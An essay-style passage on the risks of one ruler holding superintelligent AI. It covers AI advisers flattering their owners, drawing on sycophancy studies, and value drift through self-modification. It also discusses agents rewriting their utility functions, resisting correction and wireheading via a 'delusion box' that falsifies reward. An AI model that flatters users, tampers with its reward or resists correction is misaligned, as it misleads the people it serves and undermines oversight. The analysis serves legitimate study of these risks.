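Reflection could still be useful. Carlsmith notes that the possible ideal versions of a person might disagree about a lot but still agree that some choices are mistakes. For example, none of his own plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats. Reflection might therefore be more reliable at ruling out pointless cruelty than at finding the best possible future. But this helps only if the ruler's values contain some basis for rejecting cruelty. Carlsmith accepts that a person could be perfectly consistent and fully informed and still want to cause as much suffering as possible.

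Carlsmith thinks that deciding which possible self to trust is partly an act of creation, and he sees this as a kind of freedom. But when one person rules everyone, the ruler's choice about who to become also determines what kind of world everyone else lives in.

### Whether the adviser would tell the truth

Herd expects a superintelligent adviser to be honest unless its owner asks for something else. He agrees that the AI systems of 2026 are highly sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily, but he argues that an AI capable of inventing new technologies has to be good at separating truth from wishful thinking. He also expects that other people will criticize the ruler, some calling him a tyrant or a buffoon, and that the ruler will ask his AI whether they have a point.

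Cousin_it expects rulers to refuse an adviser like that. He argues that they have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI, which could let them lose touch with reality. His example is the US government's dispute with Anthropic, but that was about military uses of the model rather than flattery, so it offers little support. Mao's dismissal of the defence minister who criticised the Great Leap Forward is better evidence that rulers punish honest advice.

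Herd's argument about capability shows that a superintelligent AI would probably know the truth, but not that it would tell the ruler. An AI can understand that a plan is foolish and still praise it if its training rewarded praise. The ruler could end up with a flatterer without asking for one, by trying several versions of his adviser and keeping the one whose answers he found most helpful.

There is good evidence that people prefer flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than humans did. They also sided with the person asking in 51% of 2,000 cases from an online forum where the community had judged that person to be in the wrong.

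Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see how flattery affected people's judgement. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% higher on how right they had been, and about 10% lower on their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In those, sycophantic replies increased participants' ratings of how right they were by 62% and 43%.

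Participants nonetheless preferred the sycophantic AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. An adviser with the same habit could help a ruler forget about his subjects without lying to him.

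These experiments measured what people said they intended to do after one short conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so they can't be used to predict the effects of centuries of flattery. They also compared two kinds of advice without a no-advice group, so part of the difference could come from the more honest AI making people *more* willing to admit fault. That would support Herd's belief that good advice can improve someone, as long as the person keeps an adviser who gives it.

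Herd has another reason to think a ryler would not be fooled for long. Ordinary self-deception is mostly unconscious, but a ruler who ordered his AI to soften its criticism would remember giving the order. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with an AI, and warned some of them that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the AI less and see it as less objective, but it did not reliably reduce the flattery's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Reading a warning is different from having given the order, but the result suggests that people can know an adviser is flattering them and still be swayed.

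Flattery may also make human critics harder to bear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the main finding, given in its title, on five studies with 3,075 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. If something similar happened to a ruler, he might stop listening to people who could tell him his adviser was misleading him.

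Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and people avoid those who raise painful questions. He thinks deliberately blinding oneself is a weakness, and so unlikely in someone strong enough to seize control. But narcissists, who crave admiration, are especially likely to become leaders.

Even an honest adviser would have to choose which subjects to raise and in what order, and those choices could shape the ruler's values if the order of learning affects where reflection ends. One commenter on the debate observed that an AI might truthfully tell a ruler that studying Confucianism would make him happier, or that studying Christianity would. The people who train the adviser could therefore influence the future without giving any commands, unless the ruler noticed and retrained it.

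### What happens to public argument

Most people correct their moral views by arguing with others and having to defend their opinions in public, not by thinking alone. MacAskill fears that a global dictatorship would remove this source of moral progress. Herd replies that a basically good ruler would allow free speech, so that society could keep learning and its ideas would reach him through his AI.

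But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that groups who suffered from slavery and discrimination also organised, protested and went on strike. A ruler who needed nobody's labour could ignore protests and strikes indefinitely. Public argument might still change his mind, but only if he wanted to listen.

Public argument also has limits in free societies, because some of those affected cannot or will not object, and others have to argue for them. Chickens cannot object to factory farming, and people who don't exist yet cannot object to decisions that prevent their existence. Engineers might one day design digital minds that never object to serving others, even if such servitude is wrong.

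Wei Dai doubts that keeping power dispersed would save public debate. He expects AI systems optimised for persuasion to displace human argument and break whatever poorly understood process has helped people make moral progress. The experiments on flattery give this some support, because ordinary people became surer that they were right after a single conversation. However, flattering people is different from persuading them of somebody else's view, and it would more likely entrench their existing opinions than lead them all to the same one.

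Dai also suggests that a sufficiently wise ruler could set up new ways of making moral progress, with help from AI. He might, for instance, pay independent critics, give them advisers he could not alter, and agree to answer them in public. Nobody could make him do this, so he would already have to care about being wrong.

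## What happens when a ruler can change their own values

Arguments and advice change a person's values slowly, and only if he listens. A ruler with advanced enough technology could change his own values directly, by altering his brain or, if he had become a program, by editing his code. This is a form of *self-modification*, in which an agent deliberately alters its own mind, including what it wants. A ruler might use it to lose his temper less often, to stop grieving for a dead wife, or to stop feeling guilty.

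An ideally rational ruler would have a reason to keep their deepest values, because they are more likely to bring about what they want if they go on wanting it. But people differ from this ideal in ways that could let a ruler's values change a great deal.

### Why a rational agent protects its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently capable AI system would protect its *utility function*, the rule by which it scores possible outcomes. His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a system that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its whole future working against its current values, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

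Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the same reasoning to people. In the best-known version of his example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi knows he would be perfectly content after taking it, but he refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he would kill people if he took the pill.

There are exceptions, and in most of them changing a goal serves the goals the agent already has. One is deterrence, an example Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. An agent that makes itself value revenge, and shows its enemies that it has, may deter them so well that it never has to take revenge. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a company's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In 2010, a LessWrong user called erratio asked whether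 Gandhi should take the pill if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI.

A secure ruler has nobody left to deter and doesn't need anyone's money, so he would have fewer reasons of this kind. But he may have had them while he was gaining power. A contender who made himself vengeful to frighten his rivals would still be vengeful after beating them, and would then have a reason to stay that way.

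### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when an agent will preserve its goals. At each step in the model, the agent acts in the world and can also choose its next utility function. A utility function scores every step between 0 and 1, and each score counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The value of a future is *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …, which is at most 1/(1 − γ).

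Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and wants to win. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that gives the top score whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
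- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The AI expects to average 0.5 per step if it plays properly, for a total of 5. After typing the command, it would no longer care which moves it made and would average only 0.1 by its original standard, for a total of 1. The hedonistic agent compares 5 with 10 and types the command. The realistic agent compares 5 with 1 and doesn't. The ignorant agent expects 5 either way, so it might type the command by accident.

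Everitt and colleagues prove in general that hedonistic agents can always do best by giving themselves the top score, that ignorant agents are indifferent to modifying themselves, and that realistic agents make only changes that leave their actions equally good by their original goal. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent would modify itself only if it expected a strict improvement. The newer result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

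This kind of stability is only as good as the original goal. A realistic agent resists correction, and if learning would change its utility function, it has an incentive to make itself unable to learn. A ruler who reasoned this way and wanted his nation to dominate all others would refuse any change that made him less nationalistic, including education. He could keep learning about ethics only if his goal were already to do whatever is right, because new moral beliefs would then change his plans but not his goal.

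### Why people do not fit the proof

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has a single utility function that already scores every possible history, that it knows what each modification would do to it, and that it starts out choosing the best action by its own standard. They also assume that self-modification doesn't affect the agent's beliefs about the world.

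No human meets these conditions. *Value is complex and fragile* points out that a brain can't store a verdict on every situation. People often discover that they don't want something only when it happens or they imagine it. A ruler who doesn't know what he would want in a strange situation can't check whether a change to his values has preserved that preference.

People's values also conflict. According to a comment in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the values evolution gave us need not be consistent, and we like some at the expense of others. For instance, many people would like to be rid of the human tendency to work hardest when there is an enemy to hate. A ruler who removed his own spite might be acting on his values rather than abandoning them. But in a different mood, the same ruler could remove his pity because it interfered with revenge. If he is divided in this way, the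 argument for goal preservation doesn't establish which he would remove first.

A person can also resemble each of the three agents at different times. He resembles the hedonistic agent when he takes a drug to stop worrying about a debt, the ignorant agent when he accepts a promotion without considering how it will change him, and the realistic agent when he turns down heroin because he knows what he would become.

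People regularly do things that they know will change their values, such as going to university or having children, and they tend to underestimate the change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults about their personalities, values and tastes. People of all ages expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed over the last ten. Some of the gap may come from older people misremembering what they used to be like. A superintelligent adviser could forecast a ruler's changes much better than he could, but it could not give him a consistent set of values to protect.

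### Small steps to an unacceptable place

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a case in which Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a weaker pill, which reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He takes it because he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives, and a man 99% as reluctant as Gandhi is not going to kill anyone.

Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop at 95%. But the Gandhi who then decides whether to take a sixth is slightly less committed to pacifism. If each Gandhi accepts a successor who is 5 points less committed than himself, the twentieth successor will be at 0. The original Gandhi would not have agreed to become that person for any amount of money.

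A ruler could end up the same way even if nobody bribes him. Suppose he reads petitions from his subjects every evening and cannot sleep, so he reduces by 1% the distress he feels at other people's suffering. He feels better and governs no worse, so he does it again whenever the petitions overwhelm him. After 100 such changes he has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of his original distress. After 300 he has about 5%, and he may have stopped reading the petitions.

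A realistic agent would avoid this trap. Gandhi would foresee the whole sequence before taking the first pill, and would take none unless he was sure he could stop at five. However, the steps might not obviously form a sequence. A ruler might dull his grief in one century and increase his self-confidence in the next, for unrelated reasons, and never ask where the changes were leading.

An early step can also make later ones look more moderate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope* uses gun control as an example. When no handguns are banned, banning all of them looks drastic compared with banning only small, cheap ones. Once the small, cheap ones are banned, a total handgun ban becomes the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. A ruler who judges each change to his mind against his present state would make the same kind of comparison, even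 if earlier changes had barely affected his values.

Drift can also improve a ruler's values. A slave-owner in 1750 would have refused a pill that made him an abolitionist, but he might still have become one over thirty years of small concessions. His earlier self would have been horrified, but that would not have been evidence that the change was wrong. A bad ruler would need a change this large to improve, so a barrier that kept him close to his original values would also block the improvement.

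### Parfit's Russian and the limits of self-binding

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

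Normally, the person we made a promise to can release us from it. Parfit suggests that the wife might reasonably think the middle-aged man cannot release her, because she made her promise to the young one. This fits his wider view that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this comes in degrees. The connection may weaken a lot over thirty years. After ten thousand, almost none of it might remain, and the ruler would resemble his younger self about as much as a king resembles the founder of his dynasty.

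Whether the wife should refuse depends partly on why her husband changed. If he has learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, he now better understands how to achieve what he wanted at twenty. If he has merely got used to the idea of being rich, this is the kind of change the promise was meant to guard against. The case is hardest if he has thought carefully about property and equality and no longer believes in socialism. His younger and older selves would then each think the other mistaken, and the document can't show which is right.

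Self-binding works best against temptations that pass. Many people discount the future *hyperbolically*, giving far too much weight to whatever is available immediately. Suppose a reward of size *A* that is *d* days away feels worth *A*/(1 + *d*). On day 0, a reward of 10 on day 30 feels worth 0.32 and a reward of 15 on day 31 feels worth 0.47, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. When day 30 comes, the smaller reward feels worth 10 and the larger one 7.5, and he changes his mind. (The agents in the proof never do this, because discounting by the same factor at every step cannot reverse the order of two rewards.) If he commits himself in advance, he gets the larger reward, and day 30 is the only day on which he would rather have the smaller one.

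Gandhi could swear an oath to stop at five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. An unchecked ruler can't bind himself this way, because he can overrule anyone he asks to hold him to a promise. If he gives someone the power to refuse him, his own power over that matter is no longer unchecked. He would have to rely on machines that enforced his old wishes even after he changed his mind, and they would block wise changes as well as foolish ones.

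A promise also covers only what the person making it thought of. A ruler could promise never to reduce his compassion for beings that suffer, and keep that promise, while gradually coming to believe that fewer and fewer beings can suffer.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the long version of his debate statement, Herd is fairly relaxed about leaving a ruler free to change. He doubts, for example, that many people could hold a grudge for centuries. But he accepts that someone with mixed motives could become meaner instead of kinder, and says it is hard to predict how anyone would develop over centuries of absolute power.

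### Values outside familiar conditions

A ruler's values might go wrong even if he never edited his mind. Wei Dai raised this possibility in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) by comparing people with machine-learning systems. A program trained to recognise animals in daytime photographs may do well on new daytime photographs but fail on ones taken at night, and may even give confident but meaningless answers. Dai sees no reason to assume that human values are different. If AI gave people too much power too quickly, or put them in situations too strange for their moral development to keep up, their values might no longer apply or might give essentially random answers.

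An absolute ruler would meet such situations constantly. Our sense of fairness developed among people who could not copy themselves. A ruler might have to decide whether a million copies of one loyal servant deserve a million shares, or whether to punish every copy of a man who committed murder before he was copied. He could create beings who sincerely loved to serve him, and gratitude would be a poor guide to what he owed them. He might have strong feelings about these questions that don't reflect anything he cared about before.

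Dai also worries about AI that is trying to help. If an AI searched billions of possibilities for the one its owner liked most, it might find one he liked only because of a flaw in his judgement. It might also come up with moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

Human feelings evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, yet most people manage to live peacefully among millions of strangers, which is some reason for optimism. But that adjustment took thousands of years, and people made it together, with courts, religions and neighbours to correct them. A ruler could introduce new powers slowly, one at a time, but he would have to start doing so before he knew which of them would lead him astray.

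### The race between requests

Unlimited time doesn't guarantee that a ruler will reflect, because he might decide the matter is settled before he does. A commenter on the 2026 debate raised the same problem about a ruler's requests to change his own mind. One strange early request could reduce the chance of a good one to practically zero.

Suppose on any day the ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a lasting moral improvement and a 4 in 10,000 chance of making an irreversible change for the worse. He might make himself certain that he is right about everything, lose all interest in other people, or settle into permanent pleasure. Each of these would be an *absorbing state*, one he never leaves once he enters it.

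The chance that neither change happens on a given day is 0.9995. Improvement comes first if nothing has happened up to some day and improvement happens on that day. Adding up the chances for every possible day gives

0.0001 × (1 + 0.9995 + 0.9995² + …) = 0.0001/0.0005 = 20%.

The average wait for one of the two changes is 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The chance that one of them has happened is 84% after ten years and over 99.9% after forty, but improvement comes first only 20% of the time. If both changes were ten times rarer, the average wait would be 55 years, and the chance of improvement coming first would still be 20%.

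The numbers are invented, and Herd could accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumed ratio between the daily chances of improvement and irreversible harm. A ruler with goodwill and an honest adviser might ask for improvement far more often than for anything that would ruin him, and the adviser could warn him about requests he could never undo. For improvement to come first 90% of the time, it would have to be nine times as likely as irreversible harm on any given day. Neither side has evidence that would establish the ratio.

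The calculation also assumes that the improvement lasts, which may be too optimistic. A ruler who has become wiser will probably remain willing to change his mind, while one who has made himself a fanatic may have no chance of changing at all. Even if the wiser ruler has only a small, constant daily risk of an irreversible change for the worse, that change will almost certainly happen over a long enough reign. At a risk of one in a million per day, he would stay wise for about 2,700 years on average, and would have almost no chance of staying wise for a million years.

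However, the daily chances might fall as a ruler becomes set in his ways and loses interest in altering himself. If both chances in the example halved every year, there would be about a 69% chance that neither change ever happened. In that case, he would keep roughly the values he started with, so his original character would matter most.

### What would change the odds

A ruler who doesn't know in advance which values are best could still improve his odds of a good outcome by making harmful permanent changes to his values rarer relative to good ones.

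One way to make improvement more likely to come first is to delay permanent changes to the ruler's mind. Suppose each change takes effect only if he still wants it after a year. If he still wants 90% of the improvements but only 10% of the harmful changes, because most of those were whims, the effective rates fall from 1 and 4 in 10,000 to 0.9 and 0.4 in 10,000. Improvement then comes first 69% of the time, up from 20%. But a delay only filters out requests that he would regret within the year. If harmful requests come from settled conviction and he still wants 90% of them too, the figure returns to 20%.

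He could also try a change before deciding whether to make it permanent. For example, a machine might make him more confident for a month and then restore his previous mind, leaving him his memories of the month. The restoration would have to be automatic, because once he was more confident he might see no reason to go back. If such trials stopped half of the harmful changes and none of the good ones, improvement would come first a third of the time. They would do little about gradual drift, because each small change could pass its own trial. A month also may not show what a change would do over a century. He could test a change for longer on a copy of himself, but the copy might have interests of its own, and he would be experimenting on it.

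To catch gradual drift, the ruler would have to compare his values with those he held long ago. He could store copies of his earlier selves and require their consent to any permanent change. The original Gandhi would then decide whether to take the sixth pill, and he would refuse. If the earlier selves blocked 90% of harmful changes and 50% of improvements, an improvement would get through before a harmful change 56% of the time.

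This safeguard depends heavily on what the first self was like. A man who took power through cruelty might approve 90% of the harmful changes and only 10% of the improvements, and the chance that improvement came first would fall to under 3%. Letting the earlier selves hear the reasons for a change before they voted would help. The young Russian might have released his wife from her promise if he had known about the moneylenders. But the longer the earlier selves listened, the more they would come to resemble the man asking, which would make their consent a weaker check on him.

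All these rules would have to apply to their own repeal, since a waiting period does nothing if the ruler can abolish it at once. He would also need to adopt them before he first altered his own mind, because if he started by making himself more confident, he might no longer see why he needed them.

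## Wireheading as a stable end state

A ruler could irreversibly alter his own mind so that he feels permanent pleasure. With no rivals to fear and machines to do all the work, he could order the machines to make him happy directly and do nothing else. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which researchers put wires into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves. Writers now use it for several different things, some of which involve no pleasure and not all of which are obviously bad.

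### Pleasure, false evidence and edited goals

Suppose a ruler wants to end hunger and has got halfway. He could make himself content in three ways without feeding anyone else. He could stimulate his brain's pleasure circuits until he feels wonderful, while knowing that millions of people are still hungry. He could have his machines show him false reports and films of full granaries, so that he believes he has succeeded. Or he could edit his goals so that halfway is all he wants.

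These forms of wireheading leave the ruler in different conditions. Brain stimulation doesn't change his beliefs or goals, so he may still think there is work to do. False evidence also leaves his goals intact, but it works only if he forgets that he ordered it. A ruler who edits his goals sees the world correctly and is content with it, like the chess-playing AI in Everitt and colleagues' example that gave itself the top score whatever happened.

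### What the stimulation experiments found

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would work to receive small electric currents in certain parts of the brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds noticed the effect while giving a rat brief shocks in an open field, when it kept returning to where it had received the last one. A textbook from Macmillan reports that when rats could press a lever for the current, some pressed it up to 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of this research, adds that rats will choose the stimulation over food and water.

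The psychiatrist Robert Heath later gave some of his patients buttons to stimulate their own brains. The best known, patient B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man whom Heath was trying to "cure" of depression and homosexuality. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. But according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 expressed no delight in the sensations.

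The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *wanting*, the pull towards getting it. This distinction could explain how someone might press a button so often without enjoying it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain's wanting system as large and robust, with dopamine playing a central part. Liking depends on a few small, fragile "hedonic hotspots", which researchers locate in rats by watching the animals' faces as they taste something sweet. In one hotspot, opioid drugs roughly double the expressions of liking, while extra dopamine makes the rats want to eat more without making them like the taste more.

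Some evidence points to the same split in people. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of money, and lowered activity in the brain's reward areas when the reward arrived but not while they were waiting for it. Addicts can also keep craving a drug long after it has stopped giving them much pleasure.

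*The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a forum post that reviews this research, says that transcripts from patients with electrodes mostly describe wanting, and sometimes an unpleasant nervousness. However, *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* (Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen, 2013) describes an epilepsy patient in whom stimulation produced orgasmic ecstasy. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that stimulating the septal area, one of the places Olds and Milner used, gave some pain patients a feeling of well-being and relaxation but caused flushing and nausea in others.

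Stimulation can be pleasant, but how often someone presses a button to get it doesn't show whether they enjoy it. If a ruler's engineers aimed at the wrong circuit, he could spend a million years demanding more of something he didn't enjoy. Even someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters would see no value in that. A superintelligent adviser would probably know the difference between wanting and liking, but it would have to aim for liking rather than for whatever made the ruler ask for more.

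### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analyse mathematically how an agent can falsify its own evidence. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation. A *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and the agent writes the program that runs in it. If the world sends the observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*), where *d* is any function the agent chooses. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

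Ring and Orseau ask what four ideal agents with unlimited computing power would do with the box. A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal between 0 and 1, would program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. A goal-seeking agent would have it produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts what it will observe next, would feed itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box constantly, because it seeks observations that rule out as many theories about the world as possible, and it can't learn about the world from data it has written itself.

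The reinforcement-learning agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and *r* the average reward the agent could earn honestly in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get the top reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* > *pr* + 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold rises with the reward the agent could earn honestly, from about 67% when *r* is 0.5 to about 91% when *r* is 0.9.

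These results are less rigorous than the proofs about self-modification by Everitt and colleagues. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" because they could not prove all of them. The scores of the three agents that use the box also depend only on what the agents observe, which may not be true of people. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should instead score its model of the world, much as a person cares about his health and his family rather than about hearing good news of them. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has more basic problems, and might, for example, shoot itself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

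A ruler could be either kind of agent. If he wants his subjects to have enough to eat, he has a reason to refuse the box, but if he wants to feel proud of having fed them, the box could give him that feeling just as well as a real harvest.

### Why a ruler might never come out

Ordinary people who withdraw into pleasure have to stop eventually because they run out of money, get hungry, fall ill, or have children who need them. Heath could end B-19's session whether or not B-19 agreed. A secure ruler would face none of these limits. His machines could feed him, repair his body and keep the current on, so he would stop only if he wanted to.

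Wireheading could be an absorbing state, because a ruler who enters it might never want to leave. If he has chosen false evidence and forgotten doing so, he doesn't know there is anything to leave. If he has edited his goals, he has everything he wants, and he would resist changing them back for the same reason that a rational agent protects its goals. If he has chosen stimulation, he would have to give up bliss for something less pleasant.

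The argument is weakest for stimulation. Heath told an interviewer that his patients did not stimulate themselves constantly when they felt good, and that only depressed people responded strongly. Better technology might be harder to resist, but pleasure alone wouldn't make a person withdraw, because someone who feels wonderful whatever they do can still govern a country. To withdraw permanently, they would also have to lose interest in everything else, or make the pleasure depend on lying still.

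### Whether people would enter

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, and it would feel exactly as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. Philosophers have used his example to argue against the hedonist view that wellbeing consists only of pleasure.

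Most people refuse Nozick's experience machine when they first hear about it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 students in New Zealand about it, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the example, such as a worry that the machine would not work properly.

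Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a 2010 study, asking students to imagine learning that they had always lived in a machine and could now unplug. Each version of the question went to 24 students. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% preferred to stay if their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if it would be that of a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he adds that people may refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike risk, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

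De Brigard's version still has the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove it by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. Of 77 students, 54.5% thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

However, status quo bias explains only part of the change from Nozick's result. In an earlier version of the survey, 60% of students chose the machine for a stranger named Boris when he had already lived in both the machine and reality, and 48% chose it when he had not. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 12 percentage points of a 40-point difference to the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to the removal of other distractions.

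People's judgments about whether to enter an experience machine also depend on whether their family and friends have entered. Weijers asked 140 American adults to imagine that they had already tried a machine and enjoyed it, and 42% said they should enter permanently. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should enter.

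Rowland tested whether reality matters when there is no extra pleasure to gain. He told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in a real or a simulated life, and 73 of them chose the real one for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he should have let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this, and notes that only one of the 73 explained their choice by saying the lives were equally good. The surveys fit his suggestion that many people value contact with reality but would give it up for enough extra pleasure.

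Some of these results suggest that a ruler would refuse, because his real life is much more like Monaco than prison and a machine would have less to add. But it could offer him things that power can't, such as danger that seems real, or admiration from people who seem free to withhold it. If he lived for thousands of years, he might also outlive everyone he loved, and to stay out he would have to refuse every time the idea occurred to him. The participants were not rulers and faced no real machine, so the percentages are a poor guide to the probability that he would enter. They do show that the wish to enter is common enough to take seriously.

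### Gradual entry, trials and boredom

A ruler could withdraw into simulated experience gradually. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people said they would use an experience machine, but 53% said they would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. A ruler who refused the machine might therefore accept the pill, then spend his evenings in simulations because real company bored him, and later stay in them for weeks at a time. As he spent more of his life inside, the status quo bias that had first made him reluctant to enter would begin to make him reluctant to leave.

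A ruler might try the machine for a limited time before committing. Nozick's original version let users come out every two years to choose their next experiences. The ruler would learn how the machine felt, but the trial could also change his judgment. In rats, the changes in the dopamine system that sustain a craving can last half a lifetime, so a ruler might come out of a month's stimulation wanting more whether or not he had enjoyed it. As with any trial change to his mind, he would need his old desires restored before he decided. Even then he might choose to go back in, and a hedonist would say he was right to.

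A ruler who could edit his mind could remove the boredom that many people expect wireheading to cause, and he would be most tempted to do so when he was bored. Boredom would protect him only if he valued it, perhaps because it had led him to his best ideas. He could also keep his taste for variety and have a machine satisfy it with new surprises forever. He might not get bored in the first place. Ordinary pleasures fade with repetition, and even a favourite food becomes less pleasant after several helpings, but rats that press a lever to stimulate their brains show little sign of this over 24 hours.

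### What happens to everyone else

Hedonism has two main rivals. *Preference-satisfaction* theories equate wellbeing with getting what you want, and usually require that the world really is as you want it to be, not just that you believe it is. According to *objective-list* theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most lists also include pleasure.

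According to hedonism, the ruler's own life could be excellent, as long as the pleasure was real. On preference theories, it depends on whether he got what he wanted. He is well off if he truly wanted to live in a machine, but badly off if he wanted to end hunger and only believes he has done so. Preference theorists disagree about whether he benefits from satisfying desires he gave himself because they were easy to satisfy. On an objective-list theory, he has pleasure but lacks most of the other things that make a life good. But he is one person among billions, so the orders he gives his machines before he withdraws matter far more than his own welfare.

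The ruler could tell his machines to leave everyone else alone. If they had been growing everyone's food, following this order literally would cause a famine, which is terrible on all three theories of wellbeing. If he instead leaves people enough land and equipment to run their own affairs, objective-list theorists would approve of much of the result, since people would keep their friendships and projects and govern themselves. Many preference theorists would agree, because most people want to run their own lives. Hedonists would like it less, because the machines could have cured cancer and depression but now do nothing. The order also leaves people unprotected from violent parents and local warlords, and it lets factory farming continue. Unless the machines stop other people from seizing power, someone worse might replace him. Still, a ruler who has lost interest in the world no longer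 has grudges to settle or doctrines to impose, so the subjects of a cruel man could be better off once he wireheads.

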